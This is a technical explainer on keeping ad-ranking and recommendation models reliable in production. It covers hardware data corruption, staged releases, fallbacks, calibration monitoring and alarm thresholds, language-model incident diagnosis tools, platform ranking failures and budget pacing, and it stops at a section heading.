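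The damage depends on where the error falls. A computer commonly stores 0.5 in 32 bits. Flipping the last bit changes the value by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸. An error that large tends to produce NaN ("not a number") values, which spread from processor to processor until the whole cluster stops. This is expensive but obvious. A wrong gradient within the normal range is worse, because the other machines use it and training appears to continue normally. Meta writes that the effects can take weeks or months to show. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the size of the first error does not reliably predict the final damage, since some errors fade and others bias every later update. It also cites an estimate from Google's Gemini team that silent errors could affect training every one to two weeks.

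Recommenders are partly protected against corrupted parameters because most of their parameters sit in embedding tables, which hold a short list of learned numbers for each user, ad or other item. A prediction reads only a few of these lists, so errors in the others don't affect it. *PVF* (2024) measured this by flipping bits in a recommendation model trained on a public click log. A single flip in most embedding tables changed the result in fewer than 0.0001% of cases, compared with 0.4% in the top layers, which every prediction uses. With 128 flips, the figure rose to 40% for the top layers but stayed below 0.0001% for those tables. The test covered only errors in a finished model. During training, a faulty processor can also write wrong updates into the tables, and these remain after the processor is removed.

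Comparing copies of a model during training can reveal a faulty processor. Large models often train as several replicas that should be identical after each update. The software calculates a short code from each replica's weights, and any mismatch points to an error. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, reports that these checks caught defective graphics processors and bugs in the training software. But the checks miss errors that spread before the update. If a processor calculates a wrong gradient and shares it, all replicas apply the same mistake and still match.

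Repeating part of the work can close this gap. Meta describes a design in which separate machines recalculate randomly chosen training steps, and training halts if the results differ. This requires extra hardware and a lot of data movement. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead that recalculates the latest step only when an update looks harmful. In its simulations, this worked for intermittent faults. A permanently defective processor might repeat the mistake, so the recalculation would have to run on another machine.

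Meta also tests its hardware directly, with one program that covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and another that covers it within days by running very short tests alongside normal work. Once Meta suspects a fault, it can repeat a short piece of training on smaller and smaller groups of machines until it finds the faulty one. With 4,000 processors, this takes about 12 rounds of halving if the error reappears each time. Often it doesn't, because the error depends on temperature, voltage and the exact data. Restoring an earlier snapshot before finding the faulty machine only postpones the next failure.

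### What caused a decade of outages at Google

The failures described so far come from training very large models, but most outages have more ordinary causes. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest continuous machine-learning pipelines. Most had more to do with the pipeline being spread over many machines than with machine learning.

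Their published abstract gives no figures, but two later sources do. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), lecture notes from a Stanford course, counts 60 of 96 failures (63%) as not directly related to machine learning. Typical examples were a scheduler that ran jobs wrongly and software that joined data from several sources incorrectly. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by a Google engineer, attributes 30% of the failures to causes inherent to machine learning and 40% to causes inherent to distributed systems. The two sources evidently classify the failures a little differently, but both attribute well over half to something other than machine learning.

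These shares count incidents, not the damage they did. They also depend on engineers noticing a failure and writing a report. A stopped scheduler is hard to miss, but a model that slowly gets worse may never be reported, so machine learning's real share is probably higher. The lecture notes predicted in 2022 that this share would grow as companies adopted better tools for the ordinary software.

Ordinary faults still occur. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes three recommender services at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In one, a table had several rows where the software expected one, so a join copied each training example two or three times. This had silently corrupted the data for the previous round of models. In another, a separate system for quotas and rate limits reduced the weight of one item to a sixty-seventh of the value that staff had set. The live model was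 working as programmed, and no test of the model alone would have found the difference.

### Releasing a model in stages

Because software and settings cause so many outages, changes to them need as much care as a new model. McGlohon recommends first running these changes in a staging environment, a copy of the system where a failure doesn't affect users. McGlohon also recommends testing each model snapshot on labelled data. A new model design then normally goes through four steps before it fully replaces the old one.

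Before releasing a new model, engineers test it on held-out data, which are recent examples it has not trained on, and compare its log loss and calibration with those of the current model. Google's search-ads team got a similar measurement with little extra computation by recording the model's prediction for each new example just before training on it. This method measures the model inside the training system, so it can't detect damage that occurs when the software saves, compresses or copies the model file. Engineers can detect that damage only by loading and testing the finished snapshot.

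The next step is shadow traffic, in which the new model scores copies of live requests while the old model still decides what people see. The computation costs money, but a bad prediction can't hurt anyone. At DoorDash, this step showed that a model that beat the current one by 2.1% on past data did worse on live requests. Shadow traffic also shows whether the new model responds fast enough, but not how people would react to ads that only the new model would have chosen, because nobody sees those ads.

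The new model then serves a small share of real traffic, which is often called a canary release. If a bad model wastes 20% of revenue for three hours, a full release loses 36 minutes' worth of revenue, and a release to 1% of traffic loses about 22 seconds' worth. But evidence also arrives more slowly on a small share of traffic. Suppose a platform shows 10,000 ads a second, and 1% of the ads get a click and 0.1% lead to a purchase. The random error in calibration is about 1 ÷ √n for n events, so measuring calibration to within 1% takes around 10,000 events. Collecting that many on 1% of traffic takes almost three hours for clicks and about 28 hours for purchases, plus the delay before people buy.

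In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood give two reasons why this step works less well for machine learning than for ordinary software. A model's results depend on how people behave at the time, so a reliable test may take longer than the release schedule allows. Several models also run at once and influence each other, which leaves no stable baseline. For example, if the new model spends a campaign's ad budget faster in the morning, the old model has less to spend in the evening, and the new one looks better than it is.

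If the results remain good, engineers expand the release gradually, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then all traffic. It makes sense for each stage to include a busy period, because servers that can handle a quarter of the requests may be too slow when they receive all of them. McGlohon lists overload and poor load balancing among common failures.

The final protection is automatic rollback, which restores the old version when a metric goes outside its limits. This can take only seconds if the old version is still loaded. Murphy and Underwood point out that it is hard to decide what to restore, because the model, the software and the data depend on each other. Suppose a release changes a price feature from dollars to cents along with the model that uses it. If the rollback restores only the model, the old model will score a $20 product as if it cost $2,000. The safest approach is to save and restore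 the model, its feature code and its settings as one unit. Even after a rollback, the training log still contains the ads that the bad model selected, and some advertisers may be due a refund.

People still do much of this work. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) relied on rollbacks, on-call rotations and elaborate hand-written rules. The study's later version, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports that the researchers expected deployment to be easier to automate than model development but found the opposite. Tencent's 2026 platform uses language-model agents to diagnose failed training runs, but its design requires a human operator to approve any fix before the agents apply it.

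### Fresh models or thorough checks

An ad model that updates every hour can't go through a day-long canary release, because its next 23 snapshots would arrive before the test ended. The full release sequence therefore suits new designs and software, while routine snapshots need a much faster process.

Meta uses Snapshot Validator to test every new model snapshot on held-out data and decide whether it may serve live traffic. In 2024 Meta reported that the validator covered more than 90% of its ad-ranking models and had reduced snapshot corruption by 74% in two years, without delaying updates. Meta doesn't say how many bad snapshots there were to begin with, how it defines corruption, or how often the validator rejects a good snapshot. A check like this is good at finding a model whose predictions have collapsed, but it is less likely to find one that has become 0.2% worse, or one that learned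 from a faulty feed if the test data has the same fault.

How long a check should take depends on how much revenue is lost as the model ages. Suppose each extra hour of age costs 0.05% of revenue, and one hourly snapshot in 1,000 is bad enough to lose 30% of revenue until the next one replaces it. Without any check, bad snapshots cost an average of 0.03% of revenue. A ten-minute check that catches three quarters of them saves about 0.022% and costs 0.008% through the delay, so it is worth running. A two-hour check costs 0.1%, which is more than it could save even if it caught every bad snapshot.

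A longer wait before release makes sense if a bad snapshot could do lasting damage. For example, advertisers who are overcharged may take their business elsewhere for months. When updates reach live servers continuously, as at Kuaishou, the system depends instead on detecting a bad update quickly and having a safe fallback.

### What to fall back on

When a model fails its checks or starts to misbehave, the ad-delivery system needs a fallback within the fraction of a second it has for each request. It must therefore be ready in advance. The usual options, roughly from the least to the most costly, are these:

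| Fallback | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Last good snapshot | Predictions get worse with age, especially for new ads |
| Simpler model | Less accurate choices, plus the work of keeping a second model trained and calibrated |
| Fixed rules | Little or no personalization, and rough prices |
| No ad | All revenue from the slot, and no results for the advertiser |

The last good snapshot is normally the best one to roll back to, because it was trained on nearly all the same data as the current model. But "good" means that it passed the checks at the time. If a hardware error has been slowly corrupting the model for three weeks, yesterday's snapshot is corrupted too, so a company needs to keep some older ones. Rolling back doesn't help when the failure is in the features that every version reads.

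A simpler model that uses fewer features can keep working in that case. Its average prediction has to match the main model's, or prices will jump when it takes over. If the main model is well calibrated and the simple one's predictions are 25% too high (a calibration of 0.8), an advertiser bidding per conversion will bid 25% more for the same view after the switch. Engineers can check for this beforehand by running the simple model on shadow traffic.

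Fixed rules depend on even fewer things working. For example, a system might use each ad's average click rate over the previous week to rank and price ads. That average will be too high for some people and too low for others, and an ad that started today won't have one.

Showing no ad is the easiest option to carry out, since pages already handle empty slots in normal operation, but it is usually the most expensive. At Meta's 2022 advertising revenue, an hour without ads would have cost about $13 million. Showing no ad is still the right choice if the billing system is charging advertisers the wrong amounts or the software that blocks harmful ads has stopped working.

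An operator can fall back to an older system for only part of its traffic. One of the Tencent services, which recommends items inside a telecom payment product, replaced a long-standing set of rules with a new model. Ao and colleagues divided the users by phone carrier and region. For one carrier, the model increased revenue per thousand views by 10–31% in four regional groups and made almost no difference in the other three. For a second carrier it did much worse, and the analysis found nine groups in which it was likely to earn less than the rules. The operator switched those nine groups back to the rules and kept the model everywhere else.

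The paper estimates that this will raise revenue in the nine groups by 14–45% compared with leaving the model in place. It didn't measure the gain after the switch, and it gives no margin of error for the individual groups. The true gain is probably lower, because some groups will have looked weak by chance and would have recovered on their own. Leaving a small amount of each group's traffic on the model would have shown the actual gain, and would also show when the model has improved enough to be used again.

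## Setting limits and monitoring live predictions

A fallback is useful only if the system switches to it in time, and wrong predictions are easy to miss when the service still responds promptly. Engineers therefore measure the live system continuously and set limits for each measure. When a value goes outside its limits, an alarm alerts an engineer or a guardrail acts automatically.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and sorts what people monitor into four areas: data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use. Responsible use had received much less attention than the technical areas and had less mature tools.

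### What to measure

These are the main measures for the model and the service around it:

| Measure | Calculation | Example of a fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Requests answered in time ÷ all requests | Servers are overloaded after a release |
| Latency | Time within which 99% of requests get an answer | A feature lookup has become slow |
| Snapshot age | Current time − time of the newest example the live snapshot learned from | Training has stopped |
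| Calibration | Observed events ÷ predicted events | Bids are too high or too low |
| Normalized entropy | Log loss ÷ log loss from always predicting the average rate | The model has lost an important feature |
| Delivery | Spending so far ÷ planned spending so far | Campaigns are losing auctions they should win |
| Revenue | Revenue ÷ requests × 1,000 | Ads no longer appear on some pages |

The latency limit needs to be set on a percentile because an average hides the slow requests. If 98% of requests take 50 milliseconds and 2% take two seconds, the average is 89 milliseconds, but one request in 50 is far too late to show an ad. Snapshot age has to be measured from the newest training example, because otherwise a snapshot would look fresh even if a stuck pipeline kept releasing the same model. Revenue needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, since inflated predictions can raise it for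 a while by making advertisers overpay.

Calibration should be checked separately for each slice of traffic, such as a country, device or ad format. In an example from *Field-aware Calibration* (2019), a model predicts a click rate of 10% for a group of users whose actual rate is 15%. If it also predicts 10% for an equally large group whose actual rate is 5%, overall calibration is 1. Bids based on these predictions are a third too low for the first group and double what they should be for the second.

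*MCGrad* (2025) describes a production method that corrects predictions for many groups at once, even when the groups overlap. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits two numbers to all traffic, for 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models, it reduced expected calibration error in 86% of cases but not in the rest, so the corrected predictions need monitoring too.

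### Why a ranking measure misses a calibration fault

Suppose half of all ad views have a true click rate of 1% and the other half 3%. Four models would score as follows:

| Predictions | AUC | Calibration | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1% and 3% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.973 |
| 50% too high: 1.5% and 4.5% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| Double: 2% and 6% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.038 |
| 2% for every view | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

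AUC misses the inflated predictions because their order is unchanged, and calibration misses the model that can't choose between ads. Normalized entropy gets worse in both cases. The formula, as given in *Kunlun* (2026), is

normalized entropy = average log loss ÷ −[p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the observed click rate. A perfect model scores 0, and a constant prediction of the average rate scores 1. Doubling the correct predictions produces a score above 1, worse than knowing nothing about the individual views.

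The division makes different hours comparable. The log loss of a constant prediction is 0.098 when the click rate is 2% and 0.056 when it is 1%. If click rates halved overnight, log loss would fall by about 40% without any improvement in the model. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) uses this measure and, according to a summary by Sodhani (2021), takes p from the training data. For live monitoring it is better to take p from the same hour as the predictions, because otherwise the measure still changes whenever the click rate does.

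However, raising every prediction by 50% worsens normalized entropy by only 2% in the table. The metric alone also doesn't show whether the model has lost a feature or its predictions have become too high, so an engineer needs to check calibration alongside it.

### How wide the limits should be

The random error of calibration is about 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of predicted clicks, so it is about 1% for a slice with 10,000 predicted clicks an hour and 10% for one with 100. Limits are commonly set three standard errors either side of 1, which gives 0.97 to 1.03 for the larger slice and 0.7 to 1.3 for the smaller one. For a slice with nine predicted clicks, the lower limit is zero, so the alarm would not go off even if every click disappeared.

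Limits of three standard errors can still produce many false alarms on large platforms, which run a lot of checks. JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives the probability of a false alarm at these limits as 0.0027, or one in about 370 checks. A platform that checks a thousand slices every hour makes 24,000 checks a day and gets about 65 false alarms, even if nothing is wrong.

The real number of false alarms is probably higher, because the square-root rule assumes that clicks are independent. Clicks often come in groups, for example when a popular campaign starts or one person opens several ads. If the true spread is 1.5 times what the rule predicts, the limits are only two standard errors wide, and the same platform gets almost 1,100 false alarms a day. Estimating the spread from past hours when the system was healthy is safer.

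In very large slices, deviations too small to matter can be statistically significant. With 100 million clicks a day, a deviation of 0.03% is already three standard errors, but correcting it is not worth an engineer's time. An alarm should therefore require a deviation that is both unlikely to be chance and large enough to matter. A platform might record anything above 2%, call an engineer at 5%, and trigger a guardrail at 20%. The right thresholds depend on how much money an error loses and how much harm a false alarm does. For example, a false alarm that triggers an automatic rollback replaces the current model with an older one unnecessarily.

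### Fewer false alarms, and slow declines

The simplest remedy is to pool data over a longer period. A slice with 100 clicks an hour has 2,400 a day, so its random error falls from 10% to about 2%. But a fault that lasts one hour then affects only a twenty-fourth of the data. Engineers can instead pool similar slices, such as small countries that use the same model, which keeps the check fast but may hide a fault in one of them.

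A persistence rule raises an alarm only when two checks in a row are outside the limits. If successive hours are independent, this reduces the 65 false alarms a day to about one every six days, but the rule also takes longer to detect real faults. When a fault shifts calibration by exactly three standard errors, each hourly check has a 50% chance of catching it, so a single-check rule takes two hours on average and the persistence rule takes six.

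Neither remedy is good at finding a small, lasting error, because each check looks at one hour and then forgets it. A cumulative test, often called CUSUM, adds the deviations up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + d(t) − k)

Here d(t) is the number of standard errors by which calibration falls below 1 in hour t, and the alarm goes off when S passes a threshold h. A second sum tracks deviations above 1. In a healthy system d averages zero, so subtracting k pulls the sum back towards zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect.

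Suppose a slice gets 2,500 clicks an hour, so its standard error is 2%, and its predictions become 2% too high. A three-standard-error check would take about 44 hours to detect the change. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum grows by about half a point an hour. SigmaXL, another maker of statistics software, calculates that the sum triggers the alarm after about ten hours.

These settings still cause a false alarm every 400 to 500 checks, so a thousand slices would produce about 50 false alarms a day. Raising h to 8 reduces that to two or three a day but delays detection by about six hours. The delay is worth accepting for slow faults, and a separate check with wide limits can catch sudden ones.

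Unlike calibration, which has a natural target of 1, delivery and revenue have no natural target, so engineers compare them with past values. Revenue at 4 a.m. on a Sunday is normally far below revenue at 8 p.m. on a Friday, so the usual baseline comes from the same hour on the same weekday, for example the median of the past four weeks. Using the median keeps one bad week from distorting the baseline. Holidays and big sales still cause false alarms, and comparison with the holdout traffic helps in those cases.

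A baseline computed from recent data can hide a slow decline because the baseline falls too. If revenue drops by 0.5% of its starting level every day, today's revenue is only 2% below the average of the previous seven days but almost 8% below the average of the previous thirty.

### From alarm to repair

Suppose calibration, the ratio of actual to predicted clicks, drops to 0.75 on one type of phone. An engineer first needs to know whether the model is really predicting a third more clicks than occur or the alarm is false. In 2024 Meta described a calibration system that learned in real time from unjoined data, meaning that it didn't first match each click to the ad view it came from. This is fast, but it reacts more strongly to sudden changes in traffic. If clicks arrive ten minutes after the views and traffic suddenly rises by 20%, then for ten minutes the system counts 20% more predicted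 clicks but no more actual ones, so calibration appears to be 0.83 even though the model is fine.

If the fault is real, the platform should contain it before diagnosing it, because inflated bids cost somebody money until they are corrected. It can restore an earlier snapshot, or multiply predictions for that type of phone by 0.75 until it finds the cause. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) describes a similarly simple correction that adjusts the predictions for each task with a single number. Meta's 2024 system started such mitigations automatically after high-precision alerts, but the company published no detection times or false-alarm rates.

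Meta (2023) describes its diagnostic toolkit, Hawkeye, as a decision tree. It starts with a drop in a product's main metric and looks for models whose predictions got worse at the same time. It then compares the time of the drop with the release times of each model's snapshots, which usually leaves a few suspects. If an older snapshot shows the same problem, the features are more likely to be the cause.

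A model may have thousands of features. Hawkeye quickly ranks them by how closely their values moved with the predictions. A slower test removes a feature's influence and measures how much the predictions change. This gives stronger evidence than the ranking, because two features can move together when only one affects the result. Engineers then trace the suspect feature's data back through each processing step to find where the numbers first went wrong. If the features are sound, Hawkeye compares the model snapshot's weights with those of earlier, stable snapshots and checks the data it was trained on.

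Calibration error can also arise after the model makes its predictions. Somani and colleagues divide the error at a filter into three parts: the error already in the model's predictions, the change caused by the filter altering the mix of high and low scores, and the change among ads with similar scores. At Microsoft, the third part accounted for 7.0 to 7.5 percentage points of the error and the other two for less than one point each, so retraining the model to improve its calibration would have achieved almost nothing.

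Repair means fixing the cause, retraining on clean data and undoing the containment. If the 0.75 multiplier stays in place after the model recovers, bids on that type of phone will be 25% too low.

The time Hawkeye saved is hard to judge. The 2023 post reports an order-of-magnitude improvement in debugging time, while Meta's 2024 account reports that advances in interpretability, including Hawkeye, cut the time to find root causes by 50%. The two figures may cover different steps, and neither post gives the original times. By 2024 Hawkeye covered more than 80% of the models, features and other machine-learning components in Meta's ad system.

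### Language models that investigate incidents

Meta then used language models for part of the search for root causes. *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) reports that Meta's system identified the root cause in 42% of tests at the start of an investigation. The tests used incidents related to Meta's main web code, not ad models.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta system for diagnosing incidents in recommendation and ranking infrastructure. A lead agent forms several hypotheses about an incident and sends other agents to test them with live data. Service owners write the diagnostic procedures, and engineers decide what to do about the result. The system also records whether a query returned no data or failed to run, because an agent that confuses the two may rule out the real cause.

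Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. For faults in publishing and updating models, those figures fell to 38% and 46%, because it lacked data linking a particular published model to its effects on live traffic. It produced half of its first useful hypotheses within seven minutes. The time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter when engineers used it, but this wasn't a randomized comparison, and those incidents may have been easier. The reduction was only 0–10% for teams that hadn't added their own procedures, so the procedures may matter at least as much as the language model.

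### MOSS checks whether recommendations make sense

Calibration and normalized entropy depend on what people click or buy. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the US retailer Target that checks the recommendations themselves. Every four hours, it samples products, weighted towards popular ones, and gives a language model their titles, the titles of the items recommended with them, and the purpose of the recommendation. The purpose matters because a good substitute for a tent is another tent, but a good addition is a sleeping bag. The model scores each pair from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or lower raises an alert, and the system uses a second prompt to identify the likely kind of failure.

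In about its first six months, MOSS revealed two confirmed defects. The first was a calculation error in a component that learns from what customers view or buy together. Engineers found it by tracing alerts that clustered among rarely viewed items in a few categories. These items had so little traffic that the error would barely have changed overall click rates. The second defect was in the software that filled empty places in a set of recommendations, which had put an adult horror novel next to a children's board book.

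Nesen and colleagues then compared the faulty set-up with an improved one for 99 products. The share of pairs that raised an alert fell from 41.6% to 9.8%. The improved version also recommended fewer items, 348 instead of 995, so the number of pairs without an alert fell from about 580 to 314. The fix removed most of the bad recommendations, but customers may also see fewer good ones. The team hasn't yet tested the effect on sales.

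MOSS makes many mistakes. On 419 pairs that experts had labelled, the version in use found 58% of the bad recommendations, and only 53% of its alerts were correct. This is partly because the task is ambiguous. Two experts agreed on 85% of pairs, and the language model's labels matched each expert's about as often. In an earlier check with a different prompt and a stricter threshold, experts considered 84.5% of 116 alerts worth acting on. But a typical run with the current prompt flagged 28% of 1,773 pairs, about 500 alerts, and there are six runs a day. At that volume, clusters of alerts are more useful than individual ones.

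The judge can also drift, since a supplier may change the language model without notice. MOSS therefore compares each run with the previous seven days and warns if the average score falls by 1.5 points or the share of alerts rises by 15 percentage points. To find slow declines, it compares the past seven days with the past thirty, using limits of 1 point and 10 percentage points. The team chose these limits by judgement and hasn't measured how quickly they detect a fault. The limits probably wouldn't have caught the calculation error, because a defect that spoils 2% of the sampled pairs raises the share of alerts by at most two percentage points. Periodically rescoring a fixed set of labelled examples shows whether the judge or the recommendations have changed.

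### AURA traces failures to the code

*AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a Disney system that finds bad recommendations and proposes changes to the code. A language model first judged about 200,000 viewing sessions on two streaming platforms, marking 19.5% as bad on one and 4.1% on the other. The judging instructions differed between the platforms, so these rates don't show which platform is better. AURA's agents then sort the bad sessions into categories, examine samples from the important ones and suggest causes. On one platform, they concluded that the ranking model gave too much weight to globally popular titles.

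Other agents then read the recommender's code and propose a change. They can read the production data but not alter it, and they work on a separate copy of the code. A named engineer must approve every change and can reject the finding. The whole process cost $349 for one platform and $253 for the other, nearly all of it for judging the sessions. It took 16 to 26 hours, which is too slow for an alarm but fast enough for a regular review.

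An early run of AURA produced 904 invented session identifiers, which looked plausible because they contained real collection names. AURA now removes any identifier that isn't in its input and checks that a file exists before trying to change it. It also exaggerated how severe problems were until the team gave it the actual session counts. When someone deleted one platform's list of categories, AURA sorted every session into just two categories.

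AURA's proposed fixes are its weakest part so far. On one platform, the most common failure was recommending genres the viewer doesn't like. AURA suggested two changes that seemed reasonable, but neither improved the ranking for the affected sessions, and overall results stayed within 0.1% of the existing model's. Testing the changes offline avoided a live experiment, but their failure shows that a convincing explanation of a problem can lead to a fix that doesn't work. Most of the evidence for AURA's diagnoses comes from other language models, and Kim and colleagues have yet to carry out a planned human audit.

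### Facebook's ranking fault, 2021–2022

Facebook reduces the reach of some posts without deleting them, including posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. According to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), the system was increasing the reach of these posts instead of reducing it, and views of the accounts rose by up to 30%. It also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

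The internal report estimated that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential risks. Meta confirmed the incident but described its effect as "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", which it had detected on five occasions. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

Overall metrics were a poor way to find this fault. If the affected accounts normally receive 1% of views, a 30% rise adds only 0.3% to the total. A direct test of the demotion would have been much more sensitive:

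demotion ratio = actual views of demoted posts ÷ views expected without the demotion

The platform can estimate the expected views by also calculating where each post would have ranked without the demotion, for a sample of requests. If a rule should halve a post's views, the ratio of actual to expected views should be about 0.5. A value of 1 means the rule has no effect, and a higher value means the system is promoting the post. Tracking this ratio separately for each type of demotion would probably have triggered an alarm within hours of the first surge.

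The engineers noticed the surge but could not diagnose it quickly, so the fault lasted for months. If they had logged every adjustment to a post's score and the rule that made it, they could have compared the posts in a surge with similar posts from a quiet week. Diagnosing intermittent faults requires such a log because the evidence is otherwise gone by the time anyone investigates.

### Instagram's violent Reels, February 2025

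On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world found their Reels feeds full of videos of people being hurt or killed. Meta apologized the next day for an error that had recommended content to "some users", but it didn't explain the cause, according to Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* for CNN. Instagram declined to reveal the scale of the problem. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reports that users saw the videos even with Instagram's sensitive-content control on its strictest setting.

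Engagement metrics may have looked excellent that day. A man who runs more than 40 accounts with graphic videos told CBS News that posts several months old suddenly went viral, and that violent videos always have the highest engagement. He estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers. A monitor that alerts only when viewing drops would have missed this failure.

Many of the videos already carried Instagram's "sensitive content" label, so the platform could have monitored how often labelled videos appeared at each setting of the sensitive-content control. Suppose people on the strictest setting watch a million videos a minute and normally see ten labelled ones. If that number jumps to a thousand, the increase is clear without a statistical test, and a guardrail could exclude all labelled videos within minutes.

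Such a count depends on the labels. Among about 40 heavily flagged accounts, CBS News found many unlabelled clips next to labelled ones with almost the same content. It also found that Instagram was recommending more than 300 accounts that it had previously flagged. A limit based on the normal rate would not have caught these recommendations, because they were part of that rate. To catch them, someone has to check a random sample of what people see, either by hand or with a language model, as MOSS does for products.

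### Harm within the limits

Every monitored measure can stay within its limits while people are still harmed. Meta said that the Facebook bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". That may well be true, but it is weak evidence about how the posts affected the people who saw them. Averages hide harm to small groups, and harm that raises engagement can be counted as success.

AURA had this problem too, because it rates the severity of a failure by the share of bad sessions it affects. On one platform, age-inappropriate suggestions made up 1.8% of bad sessions, so AURA rated them "low". A rule that kept only categories above 5% would have removed them from the report. Kim and colleagues avoided this by selecting categories by rank and number of sessions as well as by percentage, and by exempting safety-critical categories from the threshold.

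Prediction errors that affect small advertisers are hard to detect statistically because these advertisers get few clicks. If an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day and the model overestimates its click rate by about 10%, it takes around 900 clicks, or nine days, before the gap reaches three standard errors. Pooling data from 10,000 such advertisers would reveal a shared fault within a day, but not a fault that affects only one advertiser.

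Automatic corrections can also hide faults from monitoring. If a broken feed leaves the model predicting the same click rate for everyone, a calibration layer will adjust that rate to match the average observed rate, returning calibration to 1 while the ads are still badly chosen. Engineers should therefore monitor the raw predictions as well as the corrected ones, and compare normalized entropy with its level before the correction took effect.

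Some harms don't need a statistical limit because even one occurrence is wrong. Examples are a charge above an advertiser's maximum bid, a gambling ad in a child's feed, and spending after a campaign has ended. The software can check every case and raise an alarm at the first violation. These checks cover only the failures that somebody anticipated. For the rest, a platform depends on reviews of random samples and on complaints, which it can count by advertiser and by type of ad.

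## Keeping spending within advertisers' budgets

Campaigns overspend even though software can check every charge against their budgets. This usually happens because the system sends out many more ads before it records what one ad cost. Pacing has to allow for this delay while traffic and prices change through the day.

### How pacing works

The system can slow a campaign's spending by throttling, which keeps the campaign out of some auctions at random, or by lowering its bids. Lowering bids usually buys more views for the same budget. Suppose a campaign has $2,500 to spend and a million equally good views are available, half at $5 per thousand and half at $15. Buying them all would cost $10,000, so a throttled campaign enters a quarter of the auctions and buys 250,000 views at an average of $10 per thousand. If the campaign instead bids between $5 and $15 per thousand in every auction, it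 wins only the $5 views and can buy all 500,000 of them. Throttling is simpler, though, and it works even when the advertiser has fixed the bid.

Either method needs a target speed. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* describes a common design, a feedback controller that works much like a thermostat. The software splits the day into intervals of, say, 15 minutes and gives each one a share of the budget in proportion to the ad requests it expects. Then, as often as every minute, it compares actual spending with the target and adjusts the bid:

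error = 1 − actual spending ÷ target spending

new bid = old bid × exp(Kp × error + Ki × sum of errors so far + Kd × change in error)

The three K settings determine how strongly the bid reacts to the current error, the accumulated error, and the direction the error is moving. If the target is $2 and the campaign spends $2.50, the error is −0.25. With Kp at 0.4 and the other settings at zero, the bid falls by about 10%.

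The controller's spending target depends on a traffic forecast. If the forecast overestimates evening traffic, the controller saves too much of the budget for the evening, and the campaign has money left at midnight. Campaigns that pay per click can overspend because clicks, and therefore charges, come after views. Early on, the controller records many views but little spending, so it raises the bid. The clicks then arrive all at once, from too many views and at too high a price. The guide suggests making smaller adjustments, waiting longer between them, or estimating what recent views will eventually cost.

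### Spending that hasn't reached the records

The size of the overshoot follows from simple arithmetic:

overshoot = spending rate × delay

If a campaign spends $10 a minute and its costs take five minutes to reach the software that stops it, it overspends by $50. That is 5% of a $1,000 budget, or 15% if the campaign is spending three times as fast when the money runs out. *Overdelivery on your insertion order budget*, a help page for Google's ad-buying tool Display & Video 360, gives the same explanation and names aggressive bids and broad targeting as the settings that make overspending worse.

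Faster data pipelines shorten this delay but can't remove it when the advertiser pays per click, since the person may click minutes after the ad appears. Pinterest therefore also counts money that it has probably spent already. Its engineers describe the system in Confluent's *Using Kafka Streams API for Predictive Budgeting*, a post on the blog of a data-streaming company. The rule is to stop showing a campaign's ads when

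recorded spend + in-flight spend > daily budget

In-flight spend is the expected cost of ads that Pinterest has placed in people's apps but not yet charged for. For each ad, the system calculates

in-flight spend = price × probability that the person sees the ad × probability that they then click

For an advertiser who pays per view, the last term is 1. Suppose a campaign with a $100 budget pays $2 a click and has recorded $90 in spending. Another 1,000 of its ads are waiting in people's apps, 60% of them will be seen, and 1% of those will get a click. The expected cost is $12, which would bring the total to $102, so the campaign stops.

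Pinterest aimed to get this information to more than 1,000 ad servers within ten seconds. The post reports a significant reduction in overdelivery but gives no figure. Errors in the click model also carry over into the method's spending estimates. If the true click rate in the example were 2%, the waiting ads would cost $24 and the campaign would end the day 14% over budget. Even with a perfect model, six expected clicks can easily turn out to be four or eight, a $4 difference either way that matters for a $100 budget but hardly at all for a $100,000 one.

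Platforms differ in who pays when a campaign exceeds its budget. Pinterest treats the excess as free advertising, so the platform bears the loss along with other advertisers who could have used the slot. Google's tool automatically credits advertisers for spending above the monthly budget, except for partners' markups and budgets set in views instead of money. DoorDash charges daily overspending to the advertiser's monthly budget, so a campaign that overspends a little every day can stop running for the last days of the month.

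### DoorDash's Smart Fast Finish

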